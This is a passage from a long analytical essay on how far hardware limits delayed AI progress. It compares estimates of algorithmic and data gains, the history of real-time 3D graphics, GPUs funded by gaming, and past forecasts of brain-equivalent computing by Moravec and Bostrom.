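Memory was as limiting as speed. At 4 bytes per parameter, the 15-million-parameter model takes up 60 megabytes, but the 486 had only 32.

EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* reports similar speeds on a Pentium II, and TechSpot says the machine produced a coherent story. EXO Labs also estimated the speed of a model with a billion parameters at 0.0093 tokens per second, or one token every 108 seconds. A model of that size can answer simple questions, but a 100-token answer would take three hours. In 2026 SupraLabs reported that a user had run its 50-million-parameter model on an Athlon PC about 26 years old. The user got 1.3 tokens per second and called the model "somewhat silly and inconsistent".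 A much smaller transformer, with 25,000 parameters, runs on the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 (adunk, 2026, *Soul Player C64*). Its developer warns that it produces broken sentences.

All these experiments ran trained models but did not train any. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token, so at EXO Labs' speeds, the Pentium II would need about nine months to train the smallest model on 300 million tokens, and 28 years to train the one with 15 million parameters. The gap is just as wide on newer machines. *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* describes running a model with 26 billion parameters on an old server chip that would have been far too slow to train it.

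The training text was also new. Karpathy trained his models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that researchers had generated with OpenAI's large language models. Nobody in 1998 could have produced such a collection cheaply. The small models' fluency therefore depends partly on the very large computers that OpenAI's models required.

*ATTN/11*, by dbrll, describes a recent project that trained a transformer with 1,216 parameters on a PDP-11/34A, a DEC minicomputer from the 1970s. The network learned to reverse a string of eight digits. This is a reasonable test of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, because the network has to learn which position each digit should come from. The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken about 6.5 hours to train. Hand-tuned step sizes cut the estimate to 2.5 hours, and rewriting the program in machine-level code with simpler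 arithmetic brought the actual time down to 5.5 minutes. The finished program used 19 kilobytes of memory.

The experiment shows that the basic algorithm could run on 1970s hardware, but not that researchers of that time could have found it, since dbrll knew in advance that the design worked and checked the arithmetic on a modern computer first. A program that reverses eight digits would also not have impressed people in 1976, when an ordinary program could do it in a few lines.

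### How much did better algorithms save?

The field needed better methods as well as faster hardware, since old methods on new chips don't do as well as new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Computing power that doubled every two years would have grown only elevenfold in that time. For language models, an earlier study estimated that 2023 methods needed 1/22,000 of the compute that 2012 methods needed to reach the same performance.

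Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where that saving came from. They trained small language models while removing recent improvements, one at a time and together. Combined, the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold saving. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

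Gundlach and colleagues propose the explanation that some improvements save more compute as models get bigger. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an improved kind of recurrent network from 1997. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. They extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and estimated that the total saving was a factor of about 3,360. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of data contributed another factor of 3.7.

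The large figures are extrapolated from experiments whose biggest transformer had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the trend would change them a lot. Better settings for the LSTMs might also narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions can change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

The small-scale results are the most relevant to older machines. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total saving of perhaps 20-fold. A Cray-1 would have needed about two years of continuous work to perform 10^16 instructions, so almost everything that researchers could have trained before 1990 was smaller than that. Recent improvements in language models would have helped them much less than they helped a company in 2023. But the study starts from LSTMs, so its figures leave out the invention of backpropagation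 and recurrent networks, without which nobody could have trained these models.

### Did data depend on computers too?

Neural networks also need examples to learn from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10^19 FLOP per model and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so a model could benefit from newer text without the latest methods.

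Patel and Han warn against concluding that methods hardly mattered. Much of the work on methods made very large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down, and small experiments don't measure that benefit. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have room to absorb material of mixed quality.

MIT FutureTech responds to rival explanations by arguing that data and algorithms themselves depended on cheap computing. This is largely convincing for data. The text that language models learn from exists because hundreds of millions of people had computers and internet connections, and storing and filtering it takes a lot of computing. AlexNet's photographs came from the web, and paid workers labelled them online. But cheap computing was not enough to create that collection, because someone also had to decide that a million labelled photographs were worth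 the effort when most researchers were competing on much smaller sets.

The reply is only partly right for algorithms. It holds for the transformer, whose advantage over older designs was modest in small models, so researchers with slow computers could easily have tried it and moved on. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay on the growth of AI models, recalls papers that had the right idea, such as training one model on both images and text, but lacked the data and compute to make it work. Small adjustments to existing designs then overtook them.

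The reply is weaker for backpropagation, which already gave good results on the small machines of the 1980s. MIT FutureTech argues that faster computers would have produced impressive results sooner, attracting people and money to the field. That is plausible, but no method for producing those results was widely known in the 1970s. If more people had worked on networks, they might have found or noticed backpropagation ten years earlier, even without faster machines.

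### Sending chips or papers back to 2008

People in this debate sometimes imagine sending either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008, and ask which would speed up AI more.

Those who favour the papers argue that researchers in 2008 had no use for huge amounts of compute until someone invented methods that could use it. Given instructions for those methods, they could have built a large enough computer from existing parts. Their opponents point out that AlexNet began the modern period mainly by using old methods on faster hardware.

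The fastest computer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, performed about 10^15 FLOP per second. We assume a training program could have used a quarter of that speed.

| Network | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on Roadrunner |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | about half an hour |
| GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters) | 1.4 × 10^22 | nearly 2 years |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | about 40 years |

With the papers, researchers could therefore have built AlexNet immediately, provided that someone also collected the photographs. Training a language model like GPT-J, which writes fluently but makes many mistakes, would have taken a national supercomputer nearly two years, and training GPT-3 would have been infeasible.

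Now suppose that researchers in 2008 received a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips instead of the papers. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about nine hours. The researchers would probably have used that computation to train LSTMs. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the result would be about as good as that of a modern method using 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which Roadrunner could have supplied in under five hours.

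But the chips could run for years and would also speed up research. A single H100 could repeat AlexNet's training in about 20 minutes, so researchers could test dozens of designs a day. They would probably find some of the missing methods quickly, though they would still have to think of experiments, write the programs and interpret the results. The papers would help most at first, and the chips would later allow larger models. Gwern attributes the field's progress almost entirely to hardware and better use of it, yet compares a modern researcher sent back to 2012 with Prometheus bringing fire. Both statements can be true, because knowing which experiments will succeed saves years of trying the others.

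### What sets the pace in late 2026?

The balance between research and scaling may be changing again. In an interview summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026. Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning rather than from training on more text. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from the results. This also takes a lot of compute, and needs tasks whose results a program can check.

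Data could become the scarcer input. Developers have already used much of the public web. Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can replace new human text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages will slow rapid progress but are unlikely to stop it.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the best improvements in methods help mainly large models, a shortage of compute would make them harder to discover as well as less useful. Training budgets also can't keep growing at their recent pace for long. On a simple extrapolation by MIT FutureTech, training leading models would cost more than the world's annual economic output by 2040. Unless AI brings very large economic returns before then, spending growth will have to slow, and progress may again depend heavily on how fast hardware gets cheaper.

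## Why did interactive 3D games also have to wait for hardware?

People imagined moving through computer-generated worlds decades before any affordable machine could draw them fast enough. This makes 3D games a useful comparison for AI, especially because researchers in the two fields often shared computers and funders. The effect of slow hardware is also easier to measure in graphics than in AI, because engineers could calculate how much computation a picture required.

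A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels consists of about 920,000 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue at every pixel. To show 30 pictures a second, a computer has to produce nearly 28 million numbers a second. A 1 MIPS machine of the late 1970s could carry out only a million instructions a second, or one for every 28 numbers.

### Early virtual worlds

Programmers at MIT finished *Spacewar* in 1962 on a PDP-1, a DEC computer with a base price of $120,000. Two players steered ships in two dimensions and fired torpedoes at each other. *Coming Gaming Machine, 1975-1985* (2012) describes people playing it on university computers, often after hours, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay as saying that the game "blossoms spontaneously" wherever someone connects a graphics display to a computer.

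Ivan Sutherland, then at the American military's research agency ARPA, had a much bigger goal. In *The Ultimate Display*, Sutherland (1965) called a computer display "a looking glass into a mathematical wonderland" and imagined a room in which the computer controlled matter, so that a person could sit in a simulated chair. But the displays on sale in 1965 could draw only dots and lines, not areas filled with colour. Sutherland gave no date for the ultimate display, and nobody has built one.

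By 1968 he had built a headset with a tiny screen for each eye. In *A head-mounted three dimensional display*, Sutherland explained how the picture changed as the wearer moved. For each end of each line, the equipment calculated the position relative to the wearer's eye, then divided by the distance *z* to get the position on the screen:

screen *x* = *k* × *x* / *z*, screen *y* = *k* × *y* / *z*,

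where *k* depends on how wide the view is. Changing the viewpoint took 16 multiplications per endpoint, so showing 3,000 lines 30 times a second required

3,000 × 2 × 16 × 30 ≈ 2.9 million multiplications per second.

Sutherland wrote that no available general-purpose computer was fast enough for the job, so his team built special circuits. The first PDP-10, new at the time, averaged 0.38 MIPS. Even with the special circuits, every object looked like a transparent wire frame, because working out which lines an opaque object would hide was "beyond our present capability".

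The only machine that could do this in real time belonged to NASA, which used it to train astronauts. Csuri (1975), in *Computer Animation*, describes it as a multi-million-dollar system from General Electric that displayed objects with 250 to 300 edges. By 1975 Evans and Sutherland, a company Sutherland co-founded, had built a system that handled 2,000 edges. It cost about $500,000 without the computer.

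The first networked maze games appeared in 1973 and 1974, when programmers at NASA's Ames Research Center and then at MIT wrote *Maze*. Players walked through corridors drawn in outline and shot at one another. They moved one square at a time and turned only by right angles, which kept the drawing simple enough for an Imlac, a small computer with a built-in display.

| System | Year | Price of the equipment | What it drew |
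|---|---|---|---|
| *Spacewar* | 1962 | $120,000 | flat ships and stars |
| General Electric simulator | by 1968 | several million dollars | solid objects, up to 300 edges |
| Sutherland's headset | 1968 | not published | 3,000 transparent lines |
| *Maze* | 1973–74 | about $8,000 per player, plus a shared PDP-10 for the MIT version | corridors in outline |
| Evans and Sutherland system | by 1975 | about $500,000 plus a computer | shaded objects, up to 2,000 edges |

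### The depth buffer and the price of memory

The depth buffer is a simple way to hide surfaces that lie behind others. The computer stores a colour and a distance for every pixel. When it draws a new surface, it compares the surface's distance with the stored one at each pixel and replaces the stored values only if the new surface is closer. The program can draw the surfaces in any order, so it never has to sort them.

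Sutherland, Sproull and Schumacker (1974), in *A Characterization of Ten Hidden-Surface Algorithms*, estimated how much work the known methods would need for three scenes. They counted a simple operation, such as comparing two numbers, as one unit. The table shows some of their results, by the number of faces turned towards the viewer.

| Method | 100 faces | 2,500 faces | 60,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
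| Check every face at every pixel | 2.5 billion | 62 billion | 1,500 billion |
| Roberts, 1963 | 2.4 million | 510 million | 31 billion |
| Romney and others, 1967 | 770,000 | 2.9 million | 14 million |
| Newell and others, 1972 | 140,000 | 1.4 million | 71 million |
| Depth buffer | 7.5 million | 7.5 million | 7.5 million |

The depth buffer needs the same amount of computation as the number of faces grows, because the faces get smaller. The amount depends only on the number of pixels, about 250,000, and on how many surfaces overlap at a typical pixel, which Sutherland and colleagues put at three. At ten units of computation for each surface at each pixel, the total is 250,000 × 3 × 10 = 7.5 million units.

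The depth buffer therefore needed the least computation of any method on the most complicated scene. Sutherland and colleagues nevertheless treated it as a version of brute force, which they called "ridiculously expensive" for the simple scene, and did not include it among the contenders for the complicated one. They mentioned the depth buffer only for the case where "a large memory is available".

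Few people had that much memory. Programs of the time typically kept distances to 18 or 20 bits. At 20 bits, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels needs

512 × 512 × 20 = 5.2 million bits,

or 640 kilobytes, for the distances alone. At the price MIT paid for the IBM 704's fast memory in 1957, that would have cost about $3 million. By July 1977, according to *Vector Graphic Advert*, which reproduces a page from *Byte* magazine, 8 kilobytes cost $275. The buffer would have taken 80 such boards, at a total of $22,000.

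The number of chips shows the same trend. The Computer History Museum's *Lecture: Recollections of Early Paint Systems* dates the first practical memories for a whole picture to the early 1970s, when a chip held about a thousand bits. A 20-bit depth buffer would have needed 5,120 of those chips. Baskett and Shustek's *The design of a low cost video graphics terminal* describes a mid-1970s terminal that used chips with four times the capacity and stored a black-and-white picture in fewer than a hundred of them. The depth buffer would have needed 1,280 of these chips. It needed 20 of the 256-kilobit chips of the mid-1980s.

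Expert opinion changed accordingly. The z-buffer algorithm was the same as in 1974, but Booth, Forsey and Paeth (1986) wrote in *Hardware Assistance for Z-Buffer Visible Surface Algorithms* that engineers could build it into many existing systems "at little additional cost".

### A picture that took 74 minutes

Ray tracing makes much more realistic pictures by following the paths of light backwards. For each pixel, the program sends a ray from the viewer's eye into the scene and finds the nearest surface it hits. From that point it sends a ray towards each light to check whether the point is in shadow, and another in the direction of a mirror reflection. If the surface is transparent, it also sends a ray that bends as it passes through. Each reflected or bent ray may hit another surface and produce more rays.

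Arthur Appel of IBM used single rays in the 1960s, and Turner Whitted of Bell Laboratories added the branching rays in 1979. Whitted (1980) reports in *An Improved Illumination Model for Shaded Display* that three pictures of 480 by 640 pixels took 44, 74 and 122 minutes on a VAX-11/780, the 1 MIPS machine that cost $120,000 to $160,000. The 74-minute picture, of two spheres above a chequered floor, took about 14,000 instructions per pixel, and most of the time was spent finding where rays hit surfaces.

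A forecaster in 1980 could have used these figures to predict when ray tracing would be fast enough for a game. At 30 pictures a second, the program has to run

74 × 60 × 30 = 133,200

times faster, which is about 17 doublings. That takes 26 years if computing power doubles every 18 months, or 34 years if it doubles every two years, so the forecast would have been for 2006 to 2014. Nvidia released the first consumer chips with circuits designed for ray tracing in 2018.

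Whitted told Fletcher (2018), in *The Path To Real-Time Ray Tracing*, that he ran his original program on a desktop PC around 2007 after changing a couple of lines. It finished in less than six seconds, so quickly that he thought it had crashed. The PC was 740 times faster than the VAX and cost a hundredth as much, so computing per dollar had improved about 74,000-fold in 28 years, or one doubling every 21 months. Buyers had taken part of that improvement as a lower price rather than as more speed, as AI laboratories did in the 1970s and 1980s.

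Someone in 2007 could have bought a hundred of these PCs for the price of one VAX and split the pixels among them, since ray tracing can compute each pixel independently. Together the PCs would have produced about 17 pictures a second. The forecast was therefore roughly right for a buyer with a VAX-sized budget, but people who play games at home spend far less and expect better pictures.

| Target | Improvement needed in computing per dollar | Date at 18 months per doubling | Date at two years |
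|---|---|---|---|
| Whitted's picture, 30 times a second, for the price of a VAX | 133,000-fold | 2006 | 2014 |
| The same for a hundredth of the price | 13 million-fold | 2016 | 2027 |
| The same at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 60 times a second | 180 million-fold | 2021 | 2035 |

Even the last row understates the problem, since a modern game has far more objects than two spheres and a floor. Several shortcuts allowed the chips to arrive in 2018. Games then used ray tracing only for parts of a scene, as Fletcher notes, and drew the rest by conventional methods. The new circuits only found where rays hit surfaces. Programmers had also made that search much more efficient, starting with a method that Whitted and Steven Rubin published in 1980. It puts groups of objects inside imaginary boxes, and if a ray misses a box, the program can ignore everything in it.

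Whitted did not make a forecast, but in *A Ray-Tracing Pioneer Explains How He Stumbled into Global Illumination* he recalls that a Bell Labs executive asked what real-time ray tracing would take. As a joke, he suggested a Cray supercomputer for every pixel, each with a red, a green and a blue light bulb on top. At $10 million each, the Crays for a picture of 307,200 pixels would have cost about $3 trillion, slightly more than annual US economic output at the time. But 133,000 VAXes would have been enough, at a cost of $16 billion to $21 billion.

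### From *Doom* to the GPU

Sutherland and colleagues estimated that drawing one image with a depth buffer takes 7.5 million operations, so drawing 30 images a second takes 225 million operations per second. That is more than a Cray-1 could do, and home computers did not reach that speed until the late 1990s. Until then, 3D games depended on software that avoided most of these operations.

One way to run a 3D game on slow hardware was to restrict what it could show. *Elite*, a 1984 space game for a British home computer that cost about £400, drew its ships as outlines with the hidden lines removed. Almost all the ships were convex, with no hollows or projecting parts, so their visible faces were simply those that pointed towards the viewer.

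Another approach was to do the calculations in advance. Robert Schumacker, who worked on General Electric's simulators, had noticed in the 1960s that if a flat plane separates two groups of objects, those on the viewer's side can hide those on the other side, but not the reverse. By dividing each side repeatedly, a program can build a tree that gives the correct drawing order from any viewpoint. Building the tree takes time, but if the objects don't move, the program only has to do it once. In 1974 Sutherland and colleagues called this "an idea whose power has not been fully appreciated".

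*Doom*, released by the Texan company id Software in December 1993, used a tree of this kind, which its developers computed before they sold the game. All its walls were vertical, its floors were level, and players could not look up or down. Each vertical strip of wall on the screen was therefore at a single distance, so the program needed one division per strip rather than one per pixel. At 320 by 200 pixels and 35 pictures a second, a 66 MHz PC had

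66,000,000 / (320 × 200 × 35) ≈ 29

clock cycles per pixel, compared with the 14,000 instructions in Whitted's program.

These methods would not have made *Doom* possible on the computers of the 1970s. A 1 MIPS machine can execute less than half an instruction for each of those pixels. The game also needed 4 megabytes of memory, which would have cost about $140,000 at the 1977 price.

*Myst*, which came out a few months earlier, avoided the speed problem. Its makers rendered detailed pictures in advance and put them on a CD, and the player clicked from one still view to the next. Hutchison points out in the journal *Game Studies* that both games depended on the PC, which was quickly gaining colour, sound and video. *Myst* looked more realistic, but its players could not walk freely.

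In 1996 id Software's *Quake* dropped most of *Doom*'s restrictions. Its developers worked out in advance which parts of a level were visible from each area and how light fell on the walls. The game used a depth buffer for monsters and other moving objects. *Quake* needed a Pentium, whose floating-point arithmetic was fast enough to handle the remaining divisions.

Academic research had also been reducing the computation needed to make realistic pictures. For example, the usual method for shading a shiny curved surface required a division and a square root at every pixel. *Fast Phong shading* (1986), from Bell Laboratories, replaced them with five additions and one memory look-up.

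Special hardware for 3D then reached the home market. Late in 1996, buyers could get a plug-in card with a 3dfx chip for about $300. The card had a depth buffer and drew images of 640 by 480 pixels. In 1999 Nvidia released the GeForce 256, which it marketed as the world's first GPU. The chip also did the viewpoint calculations for which Sutherland had built special circuits. Nvidia said a GPU had to process at least 10 million polygons a second, while Sutherland's equipment had handled 90,000 lines a second.

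### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

In 1976, McCarthy set a test for computer vision, which was whether a slow computer could get the right answer if it ran for long enough. Graphics passes that test. Whitted got a correct picture after 74 minutes, and Csuri mentions a tree with hundreds of leaves that took an IBM computer nearly three hours. People could therefore see what cheaper hardware would give them. AI researchers had no similar results to show for vision or conversation.

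Larry Roberts's 1963 thesis on finding the edges of blocks in a photograph also contained the first method for removing hidden lines from a drawing. Roberts had therefore worked on both deriving objects from pictures and drawing pictures of objects, in the same laboratory and with the same machines. By 1975 computers were drawing shaded objects in real time, but they could not reliably recognize everyday objects in photographs until the 2010s.

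Hardware cannot explain the gap between drawing a scene and interpreting a picture of one. The rules for drawing were already known from geometry and optics. Interpreting a picture is harder to specify because many scenes can produce the same picture. A program therefore needs information about which scenes are likely, and nobody could write that information as a formula.

Graphics engineers could also estimate in advance how much computing they would need. In 1974 Sutherland and colleagues included a scene 25 times more complex than the hardest one they thought feasible, to plan for the next few years. Whitted predicted how long his pictures would take by timing small versions with a watch and multiplying by 64. Moravec had to base his estimate for AI on a guess about the brain, with no program to check it against.

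Computer chess is more like graphics than language or vision are, because chess programmers had a workable method early on and could measure how much extra speed would improve play. The comparison with graphics therefore supports the hardware explanation more strongly for chess than for the other two.

Graphics had some problems that cheaper computing could not solve. Csuri considered entering objects into the computer one of the main unsolved problems in animation. For a film of the Cornell University campus, twelve students spent a semester preparing the data for twelve buildings. The standard for realism also changed over time. Each year's best pictures seemed real until the next year's showed what had been missing, such as soft light or moving hair. But at every stage, people could look at a picture and tell whether it was better.

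### Characters one can talk to

Game designers had expected better characters as well as better pictures. In COMPUTE! (1982), the designer Chris Crawford predicted that simulations of soap operas, Westerns and detective stories would partly replace space games, which he called "broadening our base of fantasies instead of expanding our hardware". *The Sims*, a very successful game from 2000, is close to a simulated soap opera, but its characters speak a meaningless invented language.

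Crawford also took part in a 1987 panel that looked 25 years ahead. The Computer History Museum's *The Future of Computer Games* compares the panel's views with the outcome and concludes that processing power, graphics and networks took games far beyond what the speakers could have guessed. Conversation, however, had hardly changed.

Later forecasts were more specific about intelligence. In 1995 the design expert Jakob Nielsen wrote that he did not expect "really intelligent environments", which would change a story to suit the player, until after 2000. Elon University has archived the passage. Nielsen was right, but he had predicted only that something would not happen within five years. In 2001 the AI researchers John Laird and Michael van Lent announced that "the graphics race seems to have run its course" and that games would compete on AI instead. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams,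 Part 1* comments that this "didn't quite work out".

Faster computers did little to improve conversations in games because writers still had to supply every line. If a player can choose among three replies at each of ten turns, there are 3^10, or about 59,000, possible conversations. A home computer could store and run them, but no company could pay people to write them all. Writers limited the work by making different choices lead back to the same scene, which also made the choices matter less.

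Doug Sharp, who designed the 1986 gangster game *The King of Chicago*, expected this approach to be temporary. In a 1989 talk on text adventures, he cited Moravec's forecast that computers would match the brain by 2030 and assumed that solving AI would require that much computing power. He thought true AI would "pretty much sweep away the groundwork we're laying today", but said designers could have a lot of fun with their primitive machines and methods in the meantime.

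So far Sharp has been largely right. *AI Dungeon*, released in 2019, used an OpenAI language model to continue a story from whatever the player typed, and took almost nothing from earlier text adventures. It often failed to keep the plot consistent, but nobody had written its replies in advance. Such conversation needed learning methods that did not exist in 1989 and far more computing power, most of it from GPUs.

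### How games paid for AI hardware

GPUs suit neural networks because both graphics and neural networks mostly consist of multiplications and additions that thousands of small processors on a chip can do at the same time. Moving a point to a new viewpoint takes 16 multiplications. A network layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 4,096 units takes 16.8 million, but the pattern of calculation is the same.

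Early GPUs could do little except draw. As game developers asked for more varied lighting and surfaces, manufacturers made the chips programmable from 2001 onwards, and some scientists began to use them for other calculations by expressing these as graphics operations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers run general calculations on its chips directly. AlexNet was trained on two ordinary gaming cards of a type that had sold for about $500 when new. Each card could perform more than 10^12 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer in 1997, though with less precise numbers.

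AI researchers could not have paid to develop such chips. Designing one is expensive, and a company recovers the money only by selling millions of copies. In the financial year before AlexNet, when few people were training neural networks, Nvidia's revenue was about $4 billion, most of it from graphics chips. Earlier AI groups had tried the Connection Machine and other unusual parallel computers, but these had no comparable market to bring the price down.

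Film studios, engineers and the military also bought graphics hardware, and supercomputer builders would probably have developed highly parallel chips anyway. But those customers bought far fewer chips and could afford higher prices, so without games, a student would probably have waited years longer for a $500 processor of that speed.

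## Have later forecasts of AI been more accurate?

Since the 1970s, forecasters have predicted computer hardware fairly well. They have done much worse with human-level AI. Some of the dates they gave have passed without it, and the rest are still in the future. Since about 2020, they have also tended to expect particular achievements later than they came, whereas Simon's dates were too early.

### Ninety-five predictions with dates

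*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions from 1950 onwards, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Ninety-five of them gave a date for a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year by which the forecaster thought there was an even chance of such a machine. He did not adjust the dates of people who predicted a slightly weaker or much stronger machine.

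Forecasters most often predicted that AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by journalists and other non-experts (39%). The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

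Armstrong and Sotala found that the fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 looked much like the rest, and concluded that recent forecasters might be repeating old errors. This comparison is limited because only short-range predictions could have failed by then. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, could not yet have failed. Nobody had built human-level AI, so every prediction was either wrong or still open. The forecasters disagreed, so most of them must be wrong, but the study can't show whether experts were more accurate than other people. Even a correct prediction might not show skill, since anyone who always says "twenty years" will eventually be right if human-level AI ever arrives.

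The 95 predictions are also not independent of one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a similar collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Muehlhauser knew of no survey of experts between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005, so there is little evidence of what most researchers expected in those years.

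Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect experts to do badly. People learn to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI get no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work and money, which they called "grind", from progress that depends on new ideas. Managers can estimate roughly when a team will finish a video game, but nobody knows when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem that needs new ideas was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2012.

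They put Moore's law in the first category. Many people had used it to predict AI by working out when computers would match the brain. This method is valid only if building AI requires no new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala noted that forecasters often failed to show that it doesn't.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec, who had argued in 1976 that AI needed far more computing power, made the best-known forecast of this kind. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started again from the retina. Each of the million fibres leaving the retina reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina requires

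1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec estimated that the brain was about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

1,000 × 100,000 = 10^8 MIPS,

or 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s.

The second step is much less certain than the first. Moravec compared volumes, but he could have compared numbers of nerve cells instead. In the same exchange as Hanson, Anders Sandberg put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 cells and the retina at 10^8, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. This smaller ratio lowers Moravec's estimate to 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS, although Sandberg concluded the opposite, that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too low.

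Sandberg's other calculation does support a higher figure. He divided the outer layer of the brain into about 10^8 small groups of cells, each connected to about 1% of the others. That makes 10^14 connections, and at 100 signals per second each, they carry 10^16 signals per second. If a computer needs one instruction per signal, it has to run at 10^10 MIPS, 100 times Moravec's estimate.

Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can build two small cells or one large one from the same material and energy. Neither of them could test which measure was better. The three methods give estimates from 10^6 to 10^10 MIPS, which differ by a factor of 10,000. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the forecast varies by about twenty years.

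### How Moravec's dates changed

In 2004 Moravec described how his expectations had changed over thirty years, in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| Date of estimate | Operations per second needed | Kind of computer | When it would be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | not restated | a supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | about 2000 |
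| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | a $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

Moravec moved his predicted date back by about 46 years, mainly because he changed his mind about who would pay for the computer. In 1974 he imagined a government project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. By the late 1990s he was basing his forecast on a home computer, so the price had to fall about three-million-fold. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months to two years, that alone takes 32 to 43 years. His estimate of the brain's computing power also rose a hundredfold, which adds 10 to 13 years.

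These dates are for hardware, but the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, lists Moravec's dates for human-level AI. In 1988 he expected it by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers, and in 1999 he changed his forecast to 2040. The 2010 forecast failed, although the hardware it was based on arrived early. According to Moravec, several supercomputers could do more than 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s.

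### Did cheap machines reach the speed of a brain?

The hardware part of Moravec's 1998 forecast came true. In January 2025 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. Its peak speed is about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which matches his estimate of the brain's speed if one FLOP counts as one instruction. Programs rarely reach peak speed, and the buyer also needs the rest of a computer, but the forecast was still very good for one made 27 years earlier. By Sandberg's higher estimate, matching a brain would take about a hundred of these cards.

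Moravec was much further off about memory. He estimated that the brain needed one byte for each of its 10^14 connections, or 100 terabytes. He noted that computers had always had roughly one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so he expected memory and speed to reach the brain's level at the same time. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of his estimate.

The speed also came from a different kind of chip. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who commented on Moravec's paper, pointed out that it assumed a general-purpose computer and suggested that programmable special-purpose chips might provide the same power sooner. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped, but thought the advantage might not last. The main processor in a good home computer still has only a few per cent of the RTX 5090's speed, so Clemmensen was right to question the assumption.

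A computer with this card is not as intelligent as a person, partly because someone has to train a program before the computer can run it. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure MIT FutureTech assumed for Claude Opus, would take

10^26 / 10^14 = 10^12 seconds,

or about 32,000 years, at the speed Moravec thought a brain required.

Moravec expected manufacturers to train programs on central computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside robots, and then copy the results into every robot. Companies now do much the same, but he greatly underestimated how much more powerful the central computers would need to be. A computer 1,000 times as fast as a robot's would still need 32 years for the training run, and finishing in 90 days would require one about 130,000 times as fast.

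Even with an accurate estimate of the brain's speed, a forecaster could not have used it to work out how much computation current methods need for learning. At 10^14 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in its first thirty years. The training run uses a thousand times as many, and the resulting model still can't do everything a 30-year-old can.

### Bostrom's range

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower limit and calculated an upper limit by counting every signal in the brain. He assumed 10^11 nerve cells, 5,000 connections per cell, 100 signals per second on each connection and 5 bits per signal:

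10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17,

which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. The fastest computer in December 1997 could do 1.5 × 10^12. Assuming that speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access.

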